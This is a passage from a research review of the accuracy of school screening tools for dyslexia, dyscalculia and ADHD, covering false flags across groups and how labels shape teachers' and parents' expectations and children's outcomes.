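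Spelling tools look for typical errors, such as "fone" for "phone". In *Beyond Detection*, Rose and Chakraborty (2026) trained a model to judge from a misspelling and the intended word whether the writer was dyslexic. It was right 93% of the time on writers whose work it had not seen. But the model classifies one error at a time, and the researchers did not test it on young children, who all misspell words by writing them as they sound. *Beyond Detection* also describes Akshar Mitra, a system that combines webcam eye tracking, speech and handwriting, and counts features such as reversed letters. Its eye-tracking part reached 92.8% accuracy on a small, controlled dataset. These laboratory results do not give a school a sound estimate of how many of its pupils the tools would wrongly flag.

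### Tests of attention and number skills

QbTest is a computerised attention test for ADHD that clinics use more than schools do. For 15 to 20 minutes, the child presses a button whenever a certain shape appears and tries not to press it for other shapes, while an infrared camera tracks a marker on the child's headband to measure movement. The program then compares the child's missed shapes, mistaken presses, reaction times and movement with those of children of the same age and sex. This scoring does not depend on machine learning.

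Bellato and colleagues (2024) pooled 15 studies of QbTest with 2,058 participants, just under half of whom had ADHD. The total score had a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 70%, and the scores for individual symptoms were less sensitive. They concluded that the test alone is not enough to diagnose ADHD. At this accuracy, about 71% of its flags would be correct in a group like the one in these studies, but only 17% would be correct if it screened whole classes in which 7.2% of children had ADHD.

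Tests for dyscalculia usually measure how quickly a child can handle small quantities, for example by choosing the larger of two numbers or the bigger group of dots. In the Number Sets Test, which takes a few minutes on paper, children circle groups of objects and numerals that add up to a target such as five. Geary, Bailey and Hoard (2009) gave it to 1st graders and assessed their maths two years later. The test had flagged about two thirds of the children who by then had a mathematical learning disability, and had cleared nearly nine in ten of those who did not. This follow-up was longer and more demanding than most reading screens have had. At these rates, if 5% of children had dyscalculia, about a quarter of the children flagged would have it.

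### Predictions from records

Some models need no test because they use records that a health service or school already holds. Garcia-Argibay and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on Swedish national registers covering nearly 240,000 people to predict who would be diagnosed with ADHD. Its inputs included sex, relatives with ADHD, parents' criminal convictions and failed school subjects. It flagged about 72% of the people who were diagnosed (its sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 35% of those who were not (a specificity of 65%). Wisconsin has used school records in a similar way to identify pupils likely to drop out.

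A record-based model can flag a child who has done nothing unusual. Boys whose father has a conviction and whose sister has ADHD may be at higher risk on average, but neither fact describes a particular boy's attention. The model is also trained and tested against recorded diagnoses, so its flags partly reflect which families seek and obtain a diagnosis.

The table compares the main tools, assuming that 10% of children have the problem each one screens for. The last column is only a rough guide because the tools have different reference standards.

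| Tool | Machine learning? | Sensitivity | Specificity | What counted as having the problem | Share of flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amira, kindergarten, autumn | Yes, to mark speech | 77% | 80% | Low reading score at end of year | 30% |
| Multitudes (targets) | Simple, to combine scores | 80% | 70% | Reading difficulty at end of year | 23% |
| ROAR word test, 2nd grade | No | 90% | 78% | High risk on another screener in the same grade | 31% |
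| Eye tracking, Sweden | Yes | 96% | 96% | Already known to be a very weak reader | 71% |
| QbTest | No | 78% | 70% | ADHD diagnosis | 22% |
| Number Sets Test | No | 67% | 88% | Maths disability two years later | 38% |
| Swedish registers | Yes | 72% | 65% | Later ADHD diagnosis | 19% |

Eye tracking looks far better than the rest, but it also had the easiest test.

### Why accuracy falls in schools

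Tools look more accurate when half the participants in a sample are affected, as QbTest's fall from 71% to 17% illustrates, or when the sample leaves out borderline cases. Schools cannot leave out children who read a little slowly, or who read slowly because they cannot sit still. In *Combine Virtual Reality and Machine-Learning to Identify the Presence of Dyslexia*, Materazzini, Morciano and colleagues (2025) studied 80 university students, half with dyslexia, and excluded anyone with another cognitive or psychological disorder. Their software correctly classified 87.5% of the Italian students and 66.6% of the Spanish ones. The Italian students with dyslexia were on average about four years younger than those without it, so the software may have picked up some differences unrelated to dyslexia.

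Testing a model on the data used to build it is another source of error. A model built from many measurements of few children can fit accidental features of those children that others do not share. Materazzini and colleagues describe a model that used brain scans to tell 22 students with dyslexia from 27 without it. It was 80% accurate in that group, but when researchers applied it to 876 people from the general population, accuracy fell to 59%, with many false positives.

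Researchers normally guard against this by holding back some data for testing. That safeguard fails if recordings from the same child are in both the training and test data, because the software can then recognise the child's voice or way of looking at a page. Rose and Chakraborty avoided the problem by testing their spelling model only on writers who were not in the training data.

A tool can also look accurate because the labels used to check it are not independent of it. Materazzini and colleagues cite a Malaysian system that classified 857 first graders with 99% accuracy. The model learned from children's test results, and a dyslexia expert had labelled the children. If the expert relied on those same results, the model learned to copy the expert's interpretation of them, and its 99% accuracy is little evidence that the expert was right.

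Predictions also get harder the further ahead a tool has to look. Most of the reading tools above predict scores no later than the end of the same school year. Amira's sensitivity in kindergarten rises from 77% in autumn to 84% in spring, when children take the screen and the reference test at nearly the same time. Some of that rise may be because the children are older and have had more teaching.

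Few studies follow children for many years. Cairney, Kazmi and colleagues (2021), in *The predictive value of universal preschool developmental assessment*, found 13 that linked a general developmental check before school to later educational difficulties. The children were aged one to five at the first check and four to 26 at the last. Specificity was generally high, while sensitivity and positive predictive value were generally low. They concluded that the checks would not meet the requirements for a screening test, although combining a test with teachers' ratings and a developmental history worked better than most single measures.

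A tool that flags few children will have high specificity even if it picks them at random. Several of the studies counted the lowest-scoring 10% as a concern. A tool that flagged a random 10% of children would correctly leave 90% of unaffected children unflagged (90% specificity) but would identify only 10% of affected children (10% sensitivity). The checks in the review did better than chance, but many children who later struggled had seemed fine at three or four. None of the 13 studies used results from an ordinary child health programme, so performance in routine use could be worse.

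### Children learning the school's language

A child who is new to English may score badly on an English reading test without having any trouble learning to read. When ROAR's word test was set to catch about 90% of the children with a reading problem in each group, it wrongly flagged 22% of unaffected 2nd graders overall but 47% of unaffected English learners. In 1st grade, measured against the same FastBridge reading test, the figures were 20% and 36%. A stricter cut-off would lower the 2nd-grade rate for English learners to 27%, but the test would then miss 19% of the English learners who do have a problem, about twice as many as before.

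The gap extends beyond children whom schools class as English learners. At about the same sensitivity, the test wrongly flagged 46% of unaffected Asian 2nd graders and 62% of unaffected multiracial 2nd graders, compared with 21% of unaffected white 2nd graders. The multiracial figure is uncertain because the group had only 170 children, few of them high-risk readers. Results from the smallest groups can be unrealistic. ROAR's word test was 100% accurate for a group of 27 kindergartners who received free or reduced-price school lunches, a result that is unlikely to be repeated.

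Even these comparisons may undercount false flags. FastBridge, like ROAR, tests reading in English, so both can be wrong about the same child. A girl who speaks Spanish at home and scores badly on both would be counted as correctly flagged, even if she reads well in Spanish.

Multitudes offers its tests in Spanish and English, and its developers checked their English model separately for children with different levels of English. Its website, *Bridging Science And Education*, reports that about 18% of California's elementary pupils are English learners, of whom more than 80% speak Spanish. A Spanish test doesn't help the rest, who speak many other languages.

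### Dialects and accents

Speech recognition can also cause errors, because the software has to recognise a child's words correctly before it can score the reading. Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with American adults. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Companies have improved their software since then, and reading tests are easier to process because the expected words are known in advance. But children's speech is harder to recognise than adults'. Jones warns that tools trained on too little speech from multilingual children and children with different accents may flag too many or too few of them, and she notes that the existing datasets are small and not public.

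A system can also recognize a child's speech correctly and still mark the answer wrong. KIRA compares each sound in a word with a list of accepted pronunciations, and for 165 of its 170 common words, the list contains only one. Many speakers of African American English end "with" on an "f" sound, which is normal for that dialect. If the word has only one accepted pronunciation, the system will record an error in the child's speech sounds. KIRA leaves out words that it could not recognize well enough, which guards against poor recordings but does not help a child whose speech it recognizes correctly.

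Spelling tools have a similar weakness. Rose and Chakraborty point out that people who speak different dialects may make different errors when they spell words by sound. A model trained mostly on one dialect could wrongly flag spellings typical of another as signs of dyslexia.

### Children with little teaching before school

A low score at the start of kindergarten often reflects a lack of teaching, especially in children who did not go to preschool. The Multitudes *Introduction* therefore advises schools to wait to test kindergartners until they have had at least eight weeks of teaching, and 1st and 2nd graders until they have had four to six. ROAR tells schools not to assume that a new kindergartner's low word score indicates a risk of dyslexia.

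Waiting eight weeks helps, but it cannot close a gap of a year or two in exposure to books and letters. Some tasks should be less affected, since speed at naming pictures of familiar objects probably depends less on teaching than letter knowledge does. ROAR gives separate accuracy figures by sex, ethnicity, family income and language but not by preschool attendance, so the size of this error is hard to judge.

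### The youngest children in the class

When a school admits children once a year, the oldest child in a class can be nearly 12 months older than the youngest, which is about a fifth of a five-year-old's life. Amira's percentiles compare children with others in the same grade, so a child who has just turned five is ranked against children who are almost six. QbTest avoids this problem by comparing children of the same age.

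The best evidence on age concerns diagnoses of ADHD. Layton and colleagues (2018) used insurance records for about 408,000 American children. In states where a child had to turn five by 1 September to start kindergarten, those born in August were usually the youngest in their class and those born in September the oldest. Doctors had diagnosed ADHD in 85 of every 10,000 children born in August and 64 of every 10,000 born in September, a difference of 34%. Children born a few weeks apart should be equally likely to have the condition. In states with other deadlines, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance.

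Elder (2010) found a larger difference in a survey that followed American children from kindergarten. About 8.4% of children born in the month before their state's deadline had a diagnosis, compared with 5.1% of those born in the month after. Teachers were much more likely to report symptoms in the younger children, but parents' reports hardly varied with birth date. Teachers are more likely than parents to compare a child with older classmates, which may make ordinary behaviour for a five-year-old look like a problem.

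The pattern appears in many countries. Morrow and colleagues (2012) studied more than 900,000 children in British Columbia, where the school year follows the calendar year. Boys born in December were 30% more likely to have a diagnosis than boys born in January, and girls were 70% more likely. Whitely and colleagues (2019) reviewed 19 studies and found the effect in 17. Denmark was an exception, probably because many Danish parents hold back children who do not seem ready for school.

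If the September rate in Layton's study is the right one, about a quarter of the August-born children with a diagnosis had it only because of their age. But doctors may instead be missing some cases among the older children, whose restlessness stands out less. Starting school younger may also make some children less attentive, in which case the extra diagnoses would reflect a real difficulty caused by the school calendar. The parents' reports in Elder's study are evidence against this last explanation, at least as a complete one.

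These studies count diagnoses, which clinicians make after seeing the child. Flags from teachers' questionnaires would probably show at least as large an effect, because nobody has yet checked them.

### Equal predictive value and unequal errors

Choosing a tool whose flags are equally reliable for every group does not equalize the false positive rate, which is the share of unaffected children whom the tool flags. Suppose that a school district has two groups of 1,000 children. In both, half of the flagged children have a reading problem, and so do 5% of the children whom the tool clears. Parents in either group can therefore draw the same conclusion from a flag.

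| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the problem | 140 | 320 |
| Flagged | 200 | 600 |
| Correct flags | 100 | 300 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 300 |
| Share of flags that are right | 50% | 50% |
| Do not have the problem | 860 | 680 |
| False positive rate | 12% | 44% |

An unaffected child in group B is nearly four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group A, even though the tool's scoring is unbiased. Group B has more children with the problem, so more of its children score in the range where half of the flags are wrong. Its 300 wrong flags are also spread across fewer unaffected children.

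The district could make the false positive rates equal, but only by giving up something else. To keep half of the flags correct in group B and wrongly flag only 12% of its unaffected children, the tool could make about 79 correct flags and 79 wrong ones. It would miss the other 241 children with the problem. The district could instead set a stricter cut-off for group B. More of that group's flags would then be right, but a child in group B would need a worse score than a child in group A to get help. Chouldechova (2017), a study of software that predicts reoffending, proved that when base rates differ, an imperfect tool cannot have the same predictive value, false positive rate and sensitivity in both groups.

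Before attributing such a gap to different base rates, a district would need to know whether the rates really differ. If group B consists mostly of children learning English, and the reference standard is an English reading test, some of the 320 children counted as having the problem may only need more time to learn the language. The true number of wrong flags would then be higher than 300, because the table counts flags on those children as correct.

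## How a label changes what teachers expect and do

Several things have to happen before a label can hold back a child's reading. The teacher has to notice the label and believe it. The label has to bring to mind a stereotype, a general belief about children of that kind, and the stereotype has to lower what the teacher expects of this child. The teacher then has to act on that expectation, for instance by setting easier work, and the child has to learn less because of it.

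Researchers have tested how labels affect teachers mostly by giving them written descriptions of imaginary children. They have good evidence that labels lower teachers' expectations, but little evidence that teachers then teach differently. Most of the evidence on learning comes from experiments that raised expectations, or from labels unrelated to dyslexia or ADHD.

### Noticing and believing the label

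In *Effects of Diagnostic Labels for Students With Learning Problems* (2025), Kashikar, Lüke and Grosche gave 413 German teachers the same description of an imaginary ten-year-old, L., who reads familiar words slowly, makes many spelling mistakes and often counts on fingers. Some teachers read only this description, while others also read that L. had a "learning disability" or "special learning needs". These are the older and newer German names for one official category, which covers serious and lasting problems in several subjects and is therefore broader than dyslexia.

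Of the 284 teachers given a description that included a diagnosis, 95 said at the end of the questionnaire that it had not mentioned one. The diagnosis had also appeared in the instructions, so a third of the teachers missed or forgot something they had been shown twice. A busy teacher could also overlook a flag in a screening report.

Teachers who did remember the label mostly believed it. Among those who remembered "special learning needs", 89% thought L. had a diagnosis, as did 93% of those who remembered "learning disability" and about 74% of those who had read no diagnosis. The label could add little because L.'s difficulties were severe enough to convince most teachers without it. A flag might change more teachers' judgements when a five-year-old scores just below a cut-off, because they have far less other evidence.

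### The missing stereotype

Of the early steps, stereotyping has the weakest evidence. Psychologists have found that people tend to see disabled people as warm but not very competent, so Kashikar and colleagues asked the teachers to rate L. on both qualities, from 1 to 6. The average competence rating was 2.94 without a label and 3.01 among teachers who remembered the label "learning disability". The average warmth rating was 4.18 in both groups. The labels also did not reliably change how much pity or sympathy teachers felt.

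Teachers may have hidden their views to seem fair, and the researchers suggest measuring attitudes that people do not consciously control. The description may also have given teachers everything they would otherwise have inferred from the stereotype. Either way, the study does not support the idea that labels work by making a child seem less able.

### Lower expectations

The "learning disability" label changed some of the teachers' expectations. When they had to recommend a secondary school for L., 47 of the 95 who remembered this label (49%) chose a special school, compared with 35 of the 129 who had read no label (27%). Those who remembered it also expected L. to leave school with a lower qualification and to be less likely to finish a university degree. The label seems to have affected long-term expectations more than short-term ones, since predictions for the next class test and the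 current school year did not differ reliably.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to the three descriptions, but then regrouped them by whether they remembered the label and left out 13 who remembered a diagnosis that was not in their description. The teachers who remember a diagnosis may be those who attach most importance to diagnoses, and they might recommend special schools more often regardless of which description they read.

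Pooling all the teachers who were given a label, including those who forgot it, restores most of the randomisation. Based on the published counts, 110 of these 283 teachers (39%) recommended a special school. The gap with the unlabelled group falls from 22 percentage points to 12, which is still unlikely to be due to chance. The 39% combines the two labels because the researchers counted the teachers who forgot as one group.

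For decades, the German term was part of the name of a type of special school, so it may have reminded teachers where such children used to go. Terms used in other countries may not have this association. The teacher's job mattered about as much as the label. Across all the descriptions, special education teachers recommended a special school 49% of the time and general teachers 25%.

Teachers who remembered the newer term, "special learning needs", were more willing to adapt their teaching to raise L.'s performance than those who remembered "learning disability" (average scores of 3.99 and 3.71 on a six-point scale). They were not reliably more willing than teachers who saw no label (3.80).

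Many other experiments have found that labels lower people's judgements of a child. Franz and colleagues (2023) pooled 60 of them, with 8,295 participants, in a meta-analysis. In each experiment, adults judged a child or teenager with or without a diagnostic label while everything else stayed the same. The researchers expressed each result as Hedges' g:

g = (average rating with the label − average rating without it) ÷ standard deviation of the ratings

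with a small correction for studies with few participants. A negative g means that people judged the labelled child more harshly.

The label's overall effect on adults' ratings was g = −0.42 (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.28). If ratings follow a bell curve, an adult rating a labelled child would give a lower rating than another adult rating an identical unlabelled child about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. The effect was largest for academic judgements (g = −0.62). The label did not make adults less willing to work with a child, and its effect was as strong among teachers as among other adults.

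Labels for learning disabilities had an effect size (g) of −0.50. This is weak evidence about dyslexia or dyscalculia in particular, because 32 of the 46 results used the broad phrase "learning disability", and only eight used "dyslexia" and three "dyscalculia". The estimate for ADHD labels was −0.30, which could have been due to chance.

The true effect may be closer to zero than −0.42. Journals are more likely to publish striking results, so small studies that found nothing may be missing. Two statistical tests found that smaller studies reported larger effects, as would happen if such studies were missing, but a third method, which estimates the number of missing studies, found none. The typical experiment had only 77 participants, too few to detect an effect of this size even half the time, and small studies that do reach significance tend to overestimate the effect. When the researchers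 removed the ten most extreme results, the overall effect shrank to −0.34.

The measured effect has also shrunk by about 0.13 per decade, either because attitudes have improved or because early studies overstated it. A straight line through the results would put it close to zero by about 2020. Kashikar and colleagues still found lower expectations in 2025, but only for the older label.

### When the label is all a teacher knows

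The effect was largest when people knew only the label (−1.26) and smaller when they also read a description of the child (−0.37) or watched a video (−0.42). With an effect of −1.26, a labelled child would be rated lower than an unlabelled one about 81% of the time.

A flag often reaches a teacher in these conditions. If a school screens in September, the class report may arrive before the teacher has heard the child read more than a few words. The flag is then almost the only thing the teacher knows about the child's reading, so the larger number is more relevant.

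But −1.26 overstates the bias. It is based on 25 results, and after the researchers removed the ten most extreme results from the whole set, the label-only effect no longer differed reliably from the effect with a description. Part of the effect also reflects sound reasoning, because someone who knows only that a child has a learning disability is right to guess that the child does worse than average at school. When a description already sets out the child's difficulties, the label adds little information, so −0.37 is a better measure of unfair judgement.

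A flag justifies a much smaller change in expectations than a diagnosis does, since most flagged children do not have the problem. The meta-analysis covered 32 labels, but none was a screening result, so it cannot show whether teachers change their expectations less after a flag than after a diagnosis.

### Dyslexia, dyscalculia and ADHD

Only a few experiments have compared labels for the conditions that school screening is meant to detect. In *Here I sit, making men in my own image*, Franz, Lenhard and colleagues (2021) asked 152 German trainee teachers to predict how much a boy in 4th grade would improve after a year of extra training. Before the training, he had made 30 spelling errors in 50 words, compared with an average of 12 for his age. Trainees who read that he had "reading and spelling difficulties" expected him to make 19.0 errors after the training, while those who read "dyslexia"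 expected 20.2.

The difference is real but small, at just over one word in 50. Trainees in both groups expected the training to help a great deal. In a parallel test of arithmetic, they predicted 19.3 points out of 45 for a boy with "arithmetic difficulties" and 18.3 for one with "dyscalculia", but this difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that trainees see dyslexia as more of a real disorder than dyscalculia, because German schools often give children with dyslexia extra time in exams but generally don't do so for children with dyscalculia.

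In a second experiment, 199 trainees read about two restless, inattentive children, one of whom had a diagnosis of ADHD. They expected the diagnosed child to do better at school, but saw that child's problems as harder to change and less under the child's control. The researchers speculate that a diagnosis explains the behaviour and raises hopes of treatment, though they concede that this is hard to reconcile with the trainees' belief that the problems are lasting.

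These results are hard to interpret because the diagnosis always appeared in the same story, about a seven-year-old, and the story without a diagnosis was always about a nine-year-old. Trainees may have been more hopeful about the diagnosed child because of the child's age or other details of the story. Nearly all the trainees were in their first semester, so they had little experience of teaching children with either condition.

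Labels can also improve a teacher's relationship with a pupil. Florio, Cornaggia and colleagues (2025), in *When learning with SLD is a hard challenge*, asked 66 Italian primary teachers about their own pupils. The teachers reported closer relationships with pupils diagnosed with a learning disorder than with undiagnosed pupils who were also doing badly, and said the diagnosed pupils depended on them more. The teachers chose which pupils to describe, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the result fits the meta-analysis, in which labels lowered people's academic judgements of children but not their willingness to work with them.

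### From expectations to teaching

Lower expectations harm a child only if they change what the teacher does. Kashikar and colleagues tested whether they do by asking teachers to pick sets of multiplication problems that L. could solve in five minutes. They scored the choices from 0 to 30, with harder sets scoring higher. Teachers who remembered the label "learning disability" doubted that L. could finish a degree, but the problems they chose were just as hard, averaging 7.0 compared with 6.7 among teachers given no label.

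Questionnaires capture little of what teachers do in class, such as whom they call on and how long they wait for an answer. Gentrup and colleagues (2020) filmed lessons in 64 German 1st-grade classes with about 1,000 pupils. Children whose teachers expected more of them than their earlier results justified had learned more by the end of the year than similar classmates. Teachers' feedback varied somewhat with their expectations, but this explained little of the difference in learning, and researchers have not yet established how expectations change teaching, if they do.

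### From expectations to learning

*Pygmalion in the Classroom* (Rosenthal and Jacobson, 1968) describes the best-known experiment on teacher expectations. The researchers gave an IQ test to the pupils of a California elementary school and told teachers that it could identify children who were about to make rapid progress. They named about a fifth of the children as the ones about to progress, but had picked them at random. Over the year, the named children gained about four IQ points more than the others. The advantage was about 15 points in 1st grade and 10 in 2nd grade, and small or absent in the older grades.

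Later researchers doubted these numbers. Snow (1995) pointed out that the test gave valid scores only between 60 and 160, and that five of the named children had implausible gains, such as from 17 to 110. The effect disappeared without the scores outside that range. Most attempts to repeat the experiment had failed by 1973, according to *Teachers’ Expectations and Pupil Performance*. In that study, Mendels and Flanders tried it again in ten 1st-grade classes, and the named children tended to gain more.

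Raudenbush (1984), in *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ*, combined 18 of these experiments and found a reason why their results varied so much. He argued that their weak point was credibility, because a teacher who already knows a child may not believe a surprising test result. The effect was largest when teachers had only just met their pupils. Raudenbush and Bryk (1985) reanalysed the same experiments and estimated a gain of about 0.41 standard deviations when teachers received the information before meeting the class. The gain fell by about 0.16 for each week of prior contact, so nothing remained after three weeks.

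The date of a screening test matters because a teacher who has listened to a child read well for three months has good grounds to doubt a wrong flag, while a teacher who met the child last week does not. California's rule that schools must wait until the 91st day of kindergarten to screen children should therefore reduce both wrong flags and the effects of labels, particularly on wrongly flagged children. The protection may not last if the flag stays in the child's record, because next year's teacher can read it before meeting the child.

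Almost all of these experiments raised teachers' expectations. Researchers cannot ethically tell teachers that randomly chosen children will fail, so they know much less about the effect of bad news, such as a flag. The existing results on negative expectations are mixed.

Jussim and Harber reviewed the research on teacher expectations in 2005. Learning & the Brain's *The Pygmalion Effect* quotes their conclusion that self-fulfilling prophecies occur in classrooms but are "typically small" and do not build up much over time. They argue that teachers' expectations predict results mainly because teachers judge their pupils fairly accurately. Many studies cannot separate accurate judgement from a self-fulfilling prophecy. The same article cites a later review by Wang and colleagues, who found that 40% of studies on expectations and academic results did not account for how well pupils were doing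 at the start.

Jussim and Harber put the typical effect at about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations of achievement for each standard deviation of expectation. As a rough estimate, if a label lowers expectations by 0.42 standard deviations, the child would lose about 0.04 to 0.08 standard deviations of achievement. Goodman and colleagues found that special education raised achievement by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, more than twice as much. A label effect of this size would therefore be small compared with the benefit of good support, but a child who gets no support would have no gain to offset it.

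The estimate assumes that teachers respond to real flags as people in experiments respond to descriptions. It is also an average, and Jussim and Harber found stronger effects among pupils from stigmatised groups. Some of these pupils, such as children learning English, are also more likely to be wrongly flagged.

Small effects on test scores may still matter later in life. Papageorge, Gershenson and Kang (2020) used cases in which two teachers disagreed about how far the same American 10th grader would go in education. Higher expectations raised the pupil's chance of finishing college. Using these disagreements helps to rule out the possibility that the teachers had simply predicted correctly, but the finding may not apply to children as young as kindergartners.

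### Evidence from English-learner status

American schools give many five-year-olds another label based on a test score. Children who speak another language at home take an English test, and schools classify those who score below a cut-off as English learners. *To Be or Not to Be EL* (Umansky, 2016) compares children just above and just below the cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity. These children speak English about equally well, so any later difference between them should come from the classification. Education Week (2016) reported that the children classified as English learners scored substantially lower in maths and English from 2nd to 10th grade.

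Umansky blames lower expectations and stigma for the fall in scores, but the classification also changes a child's schooling. It can bring specialist teaching, separation from fluent classmates or a place in a lower set. The fall is the combined effect of all these changes, and the finding applies only to children whose English was already fairly good.

*English Learner Labeling* (Umansky and Dumont, 2021) examined teachers' expectations of children classified as English learners. States and districts use different tests and cut-offs, so the same child could be classified as an English learner in one place but not in another. The researchers used a national survey that gave every child the same English test, and matched children who had equal scores but different classifications. The sample contained 2,166 pupils (Mitchell, 2019, *Study: English Learners Stigmatized by Teachers*). Teachers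 rated the academic skills of the classified children lower.

The researchers distinguish a direct effect, in which the label itself biases the teacher, from an indirect effect, in which the child's lessons get worse, the child learns less and the teacher notices. The timing suggests at least some of the effect is indirect. A biased first impression should be strongest in kindergarten, when teachers know least about the child. But according to the magazine Phi Delta Kappan, the gap was largest in 1st and 2nd grade, and was not significant for language arts or maths in kindergarten. Alternatively, the label may matter more once it is in the file that each new teacher receives.

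In bilingual classes, teachers rated classified and unclassified children about the same. These teachers may see a second language as an asset, and may be better able to tell limited English from limited ability. A reading specialist who understands the limits of a screening score might be less affected by a flag for similar reasons, but nobody has tested this.

These findings do not settle whether such labels harm children. As Umansky and Dumont point out, Shin (2018) found that classification in kindergarten improved later achievement. The effects probably depend on what a school does for the children it classifies, as the effects of dyslexia laws do.

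### Flags from software and flags from colleagues

Teachers may give a computer's flag more or less weight than a colleague's opinion. Experiments have compared the two sources, but the ones described here studied marks and decisions about tutoring, and none used a flag for dyslexia, dyscalculia or ADHD.

When teachers can choose, they prefer human judgement to a computer's. Kaufmann and Budescu (2019), in *Algorithm Aversion by Teachers?*, asked teachers which of several pupils should get extra maths tutoring. In one experiment, 162 teachers and trainees could request advice from a school counsellor, a computer model or both. They requested no advice for 72% of the decisions. When they consulted only one source, they chose the counsellor 113 times out of 137. Kaufmann (2021), in *Algorithm appreciation or aversion?*, calls the general tendency algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a computer's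 judgement even when it could improve a decision. In a small Singapore study, *Human or AI?* (2025), teachers likewise trusted scores from teaching assistants slightly more than scores from AI.

Schools do not usually ask teachers whether they want a flag, however. In Kaufmann and Budescu's other experiment, advice appeared on the screen without teachers asking for it. They followed the counsellor in 62% of decisions and the computer model in 56%, a difference that was not significant. When the two disagreed, teachers sided with the model 46% of the time. So the preference for a human adviser mostly disappeared once teachers saw the advice.

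An experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers tested whether they catch a machine's mistakes (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*). Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise wrongly marked 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the pupil's five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark, which was 8 or 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the original mark and others that an AI system had. Each teacher then gave a new mark.

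When the original mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.4 points away from the fair mark on average. Those who thought it came from AI ended up about 0.3 points (22%) further away. When the mark was too generous, the supposed source made no significant difference.

A flag is more like the harsh mark, because it is an unfavourable judgement of a child. Teachers may therefore let a wrong flag stand more often if it comes from software. The effect was modest, but the Greek teachers had an easier task than judging a flag, because they had a list of correct answers. A kindergarten teacher has nothing comparable that shows whether a child will have dyslexia.

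The reasons for the effect are less clear. The researchers attribute most of it to teachers seeing the AI as competent, but they report that teachers rated the colleague as more able than the AI in both versions of the experiment. They asked for these ratings only after the teachers had marked the work, so some teachers may have been justifying the marks they had given. The effect seemed strongest among younger teachers and those confident with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain.

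The effort of challenging a flag probably also discourages teachers from doing so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions on a labelling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A teacher who doubts a flag has to find time to listen to the child read, and perhaps to write a note explaining why the software was wrong.

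A colleague's judgement is not necessarily safer to rely on than a test score. Teachers see clinical levels of ADHD symptoms in more pupils than have the disorder, according to *Elementary School Teachers’ and Counselors’ Decisions on Referring Students for Evaluation*. Their ratings also vary with the pupil's sex, age and relationship with the teacher, while a test score does not depend on whether the teacher likes the child.

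A test score can also correct a teacher's expectations when they are too low. In the Netherlands, primary teachers recommend a secondary-school track for each pupil. *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?* (2025) examines what happened when teachers could raise their recommendation after seeing a standardised test score. The advice improved overall, and teachers raised it more often for pupils from immigrant and poorer families. Some pupils ended up in a track that was too hard and had to move. Early screening might help in the same way if a good score leads a teacher to reconsider a child who seemed slow.

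The danger is to the children the tool misses. People who rely on automated systems tend to overlook problems the systems have not flagged, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A teacher worried about a boy's reading might stop worrying if the software doesn't flag him.

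## How families and children respond to a flag

Most parents learn about a flag from a letter. A mother who reads that her five-year-old is "at risk" of reading difficulties, or in the "Far Below" band, may take this for a diagnosis. Unless the letter explains it, she may not know that most flagged children do not have the difficulty they were flagged for.

### What parents do with the result

A parent whose child is flagged may worry and begin to expect less of the child. The parent may also practise letter sounds with the child in the evenings, which probably does some good whether or not the flag was right, unless it becomes a struggle that discourages the child from reading. Some parents may press the school for a full evaluation or pay several thousand dollars for a private one. If the evaluation finds no problem, the worry may end.

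A randomised experiment in Malawi gives some idea of how parents act on information about their children's performance. Dizon-Ross (2019), in *Parents' Beliefs about Their Children's Academic Ability*, told some parents clearly how well their children were doing at school. Many had been mistaken about this. The informed parents chose learning materials closer to each child's level, and became more likely to keep their stronger children in school and less likely to keep their weaker ones in. American parents do not decide whether a five-year-old stays in school, but they do decide how much time and money to spend on each child. Accurate results should improve those decisions, and wrong flags should make them worse.

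Whether anyone seeks a diagnosis depends on the family as well as the child. *The impact of the dyslexia label on academic outlook and aspirations* (Knight, 2021) used a survey that follows thousands of British children born in 2000 and 2001. Among children with the same reading and maths scores at age seven, those whose parents had a postgraduate qualification had about 2.6 times the odds of being described as dyslexic as those whose parents had the lowest qualifications. More educated parents may be quicker to suspect dyslexia, and better able to pay for an assessment or argue with a school. Universal screening could narrow this gap if schools assess every flagged child, but it could widen the gap if schools only send a letter, because more educated parents are best placed to act on the letter.

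### Parents' expectations

In *Stigma of a Label*, Shifrer (2013) used a survey of about 11,740 US high-school pupils to compare those labelled with a learning disability with others who achieved and behaved similarly. Parents and teachers expected the labelled pupils to go less far in education. The labelled pupils also expected less of themselves, and Shifrer traced part of that difference to their parents' lower expectations and a larger part to their teachers'. Using the same survey in *Stigma and Stratification Limiting the Math Course Progression of Adolescents*, Shifrer (2016) found that labelled pupils also got less far in maths courses. Earlier placement in lower courses and teachers' lower expectations explained part of the gap.

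A parent may know things that a survey does not record, such as how long homework takes, so some of these lower expectations may be accurate. In Knight's study, parents and teachers rated how likely each child was to go to university, from 1 ("not likely at all") to 4 ("very likely"). Before any adjustment, parents rated children with a dyslexia label 0.42 points lower than other children, and teachers rated them 0.74 points lower. When Knight compared the labelled children with unlabelled children who had similar test scores and family backgrounds, the parents' gap fell to between 0.16 and 0.19 points, depending on the method, and the teachers' gap fell to between 0.16 and 0.26.

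The parents' remaining gap is as large as it would be if the label had led about one parent in six to choose the next lower answer. On average, parents of labelled children still thought university "fairly likely".

### Babies described as premature

In a series of experiments, researchers told adults that a healthy, full-term baby was premature. Because the label was false, these experiments resemble a false positive more closely than studies of diagnosed children do.

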